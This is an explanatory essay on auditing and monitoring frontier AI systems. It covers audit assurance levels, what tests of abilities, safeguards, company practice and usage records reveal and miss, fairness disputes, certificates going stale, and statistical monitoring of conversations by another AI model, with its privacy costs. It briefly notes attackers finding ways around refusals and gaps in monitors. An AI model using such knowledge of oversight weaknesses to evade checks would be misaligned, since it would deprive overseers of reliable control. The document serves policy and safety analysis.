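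Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 1 was already possible and expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026. Their tentative dates were early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, provided that large investments started soon.

Illinois does not specify an assurance level for the audit it requires. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). That is about the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a level 2 audit, and 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the requirement covers. The fine alone gives a company little reason to pay for a rigorous audit, though customers or bad publicity might.

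The proposal has other limits. It focuses on developers that keep their weights private and does not cover companies that only deploy someone else's model. Some of its contributors also work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain from more demand for audits. This interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but a government should get its own estimate of how much auditing is worth buying.

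### Four places to look for danger

Even a level 4 audit would not produce a complete list of uses. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that assessors find it hard to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system, and that experts have little agreement on which risks matter most. Auditors can instead check the model's abilities, its safeguards, the company's practices and records of how people have used the model for signs of danger.

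| What the auditor examines | What this can reveal | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities, by setting the model difficult tasks with its safeguards off | Whether it can help with hacking or weapons | Harm from tasks it does badly, or from the setting, such as unfair hiring |
| Safeguards, by trying to get forbidden answers | Weak filters and ways around refusals | Innocent-looking requests with a harmful purpose, and copies without safeguards |
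| Company practice, by reading records and interviewing staff | Skipped tests, poor security and slow responses to incidents | Dangers that neither the company nor its auditor has considered |
| Records of use, by sampling conversations and complaints | Unexpected uses and conversations that go wrong gradually | What users do afterwards, people outside the conversation and privately run copies |

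Tests of ability have an important advantage when uses are open-ended. A convincing finding that a model cannot help someone make a weapon applies no matter who asks, how they word the request or which product they use, unless someone later adds tools or training that give it that ability.

That argument weakens as models improve. Gomez and colleagues note that developers' models have begun to cross the developers' own danger thresholds, after which a developer has to show that its safeguards work. But safeguards let some harmful requests through, and attackers keep finding new ways around them. Even a test that finds no failures can't rule out a low failure rate, as the rule of three shows, and a low rate could still mean many failures for a provider that receives billions of requests. An auditor who could once report that a model was unable to do something may now be able to report only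 that it usually refuses.

A safeguard also cannot distinguish a program's owner from a criminal when both ask the same question about the same faulty code. A provider might verify customers' identities before giving them access to its best hacking tools, and an auditor could test those checks, but a customer who passes can still misuse the tools.

Other harms depend more on the setting than on forbidden abilities. Suppose a hospital tool leaves an important symptom out of 1 percent of its summaries. Doctors who always read the full notes may catch every omission. But if nurses start using the summaries to decide which patients to call first, 100 patients in every 10,000 could wait too long. An auditor examining the provider would find the same error rate in both cases, and would have to visit the hospital to learn that the tool had become dangerous.

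*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes a similar case for examining systems after release. It suggests auditing six categories taken from a report by NIST, the US standards agency: performance, the surrounding infrastructure, how people interact with the system, safety and security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on society. Infrastructure logs might show that the hospital's tool was working perfectly, while an audit of how people interact with it would find the nurses' mistake. Vadlamani and colleagues concede that there are no good benchmarks for judging such interactions.

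Usage records can also reveal a purpose nobody imagined, but only after someone has tried it, which may be too late if the purpose is making a biological weapon.

### Two honest auditors can disagree

An auditor needs a clear standard as well as good evidence. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was unfair because it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a risk score meant the same thing for every group.

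Both claims can be true, as these invented figures show.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Labelled high-risk | 600, of whom 70% reoffend | 200, of whom 70% reoffend |
| Labelled low-risk | 400, of whom 20% reoffend | 800, of whom 20% reoffend |
| Share of people who do not reoffend but get the high-risk label | 180 of 500, or 36% | 60 of 700, or 9% |

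The labels are equally accurate for both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label as such a person in the other group. The tool would therefore pass an audit that compared the accuracy of the labels but fail one that compared false alarms. More data would not settle the dispute, because the auditors agree on every number and someone still has to decide which kind of fairness matters in court.

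Standards for safety are even less settled. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that much safety research relies on people recognizing unsafe behaviour when they see it. An auditor cannot tell from a rule such as "the model must not help with cyberattacks" whether explaining a known software flaw to a student is a violation. The limits might have to differ for a classroom, a security company and an anonymous user.

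### Harm that develops during use

A chatbot that remembers its users can behave differently with each of them. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits miss the resulting harms. Auditors often send single questions to a version with no memory, compare broad groups such as men and women, and assume that what counts as harm never changes.

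Cha gives the example of someone who at first enjoys recommendations for food from their own culture but later finds them stereotyped. An auditor who read only one recommendation might see nothing wrong. Two people from the same ethnic group could also react differently to the same answer, so a group average would hide individual experiences.

Dividing users into smaller groups solves only part of this problem. If an auditor records six characteristics with four possible values each, there are:

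*4⁶ = 4,096 groups*

A sample of 100,000 conversations, spread evenly across the groups, would contain about 24 from each. Even if none of a group's 24 conversations showed a failure, the auditor could not rule out a failure rate of 12 percent. The auditor would also need to collect six pieces of personal information about every user.

Cha proposes instead that users and communities keep reporting and redefining harm as they use a system. The paper offers arguments and examples, but no experiment showing that this approach would find more harm than existing audits. The proposal also focuses on harms that users notice and dislike, so it could miss the potentially disempowering conversations that users tended to rate highly in Anthropic's study.

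Asking users works even less well for harm to outsiders. A man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague is unlikely to report himself, and she may never have used the product. An auditor could take complaints from non-users and look for evidence in police records, but neither would help someone who never learned that the image existed.

### Why a certificate ages quickly

An audit describes a company and its models at one point in time. The provider may then change a filter, add a search tool or send some requests to a different model. Users and attackers also change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the underlying model stays the same.

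Gomez and colleagues expect audit findings from model tests to go out of date fastest, because attackers' methods and the models change rapidly. Findings about access controls and monitoring should last longer, and findings about who can stop a release should last longest. The next table illustrates these differences with invented weekly chances that a change makes a finding wrong.

| Finding | Chance of becoming wrong each week | Still right after 13 weeks | Still right after a year |
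|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses dangerous requests | 5% | 51% | 7% |
| The monitoring system works | 2% | 77% | 35% |
| The safety committee can stop a release | 0.5% | 94% | 77% |

An annual audit might be frequent enough to check the safety committee but not the model. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. More frequent testing would help, but it would cost more and could delay releases.

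Brundage and colleagues propose a certificate that names the model version, safety settings and product it covers, and lapses or loses status when any of these changes materially. In aviation, an organisation must similarly seek an amended approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. But nobody has agreed how large a change to an AI system must be to count as material. If every small update cancelled the certificate, companies would rarely have a valid one, but if only a new model did, a company could connect a certified model to a bank's payment system and keep its certificate.

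### What continuous monitoring would take

A monitor needs a measurable limit, a regular supply of data, and a rule for deciding when to raise the alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues treat monitoring as a statistical problem, because the data are noisy and often nobody knows the right answer. For example, a chatbot's provider may never learn whether its medical advice hurt someone, whereas a bank may find out within weeks that a payment was fraudulent.

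Suppose a billion people each have one conversation a day with a model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, and then an update doubles that rate. A monitor that checked 300,000 random conversations a day would find, on average, about 30 dangerous answers a day before the update and 60 after it. An alarm set to go off at 49 dangerous answers in a day would have a better than 90 percent chance of catching the change on the first day, and would go off by mistake about once in 1,000 days. If the monitor tracked 100 dangers, each with that false alarm rate, it would raise about three false alarms a month.

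This assumes that the monitor recognizes every dangerous answer. No team of people could easily read 300,000 conversations a day, so another AI model would probably read most of them. Vadlamani and colleagues ask who would then audit that model. People could check a sample of its decisions, but the sample would need to include conversations it had passed as well as those it had flagged.

Finding a problem does not fix it. Vadlamani and colleagues note that developers cannot retrain a whole model in the short time available after an alarm. A provider might instead be able to restore the previous version, tighten a filter or disconnect a tool.

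The cost to privacy can be large even with a small sample. In this example, the monitor examines only 0.03 percent of conversations. The chance that it examines at least one of a person's conversations in a year is:

*1 − (1 − 0.0003)³⁶⁵ ≈ 10 percent*

That is about 100 million people, some of whom will have written about an illness, a marriage or a crime. Their conversations may also describe relatives, patients or colleagues who never used the model. Monitoring meant to protect outsiders from other harms can therefore put their privacy at risk.

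Cha adds that the burden would be uneven. A personalized system might have to learn a lot about a person from a minority group before it could identify what that person found harmful. The people most at risk of poor treatment would then have to reveal and explain the most.

Some of this exposure is avoidable. The provider could remove names, delete conversations after checking them, and let an auditor run tests inside a secure computer that releases only the results. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, though only with small models that were not in public use. A hospital could count errors on its own computers and send the auditor only the totals. This would protect patients well, but someone would have to decide beforehand which errors to count, so the totals would not include kinds of harm that nobody had thought of.
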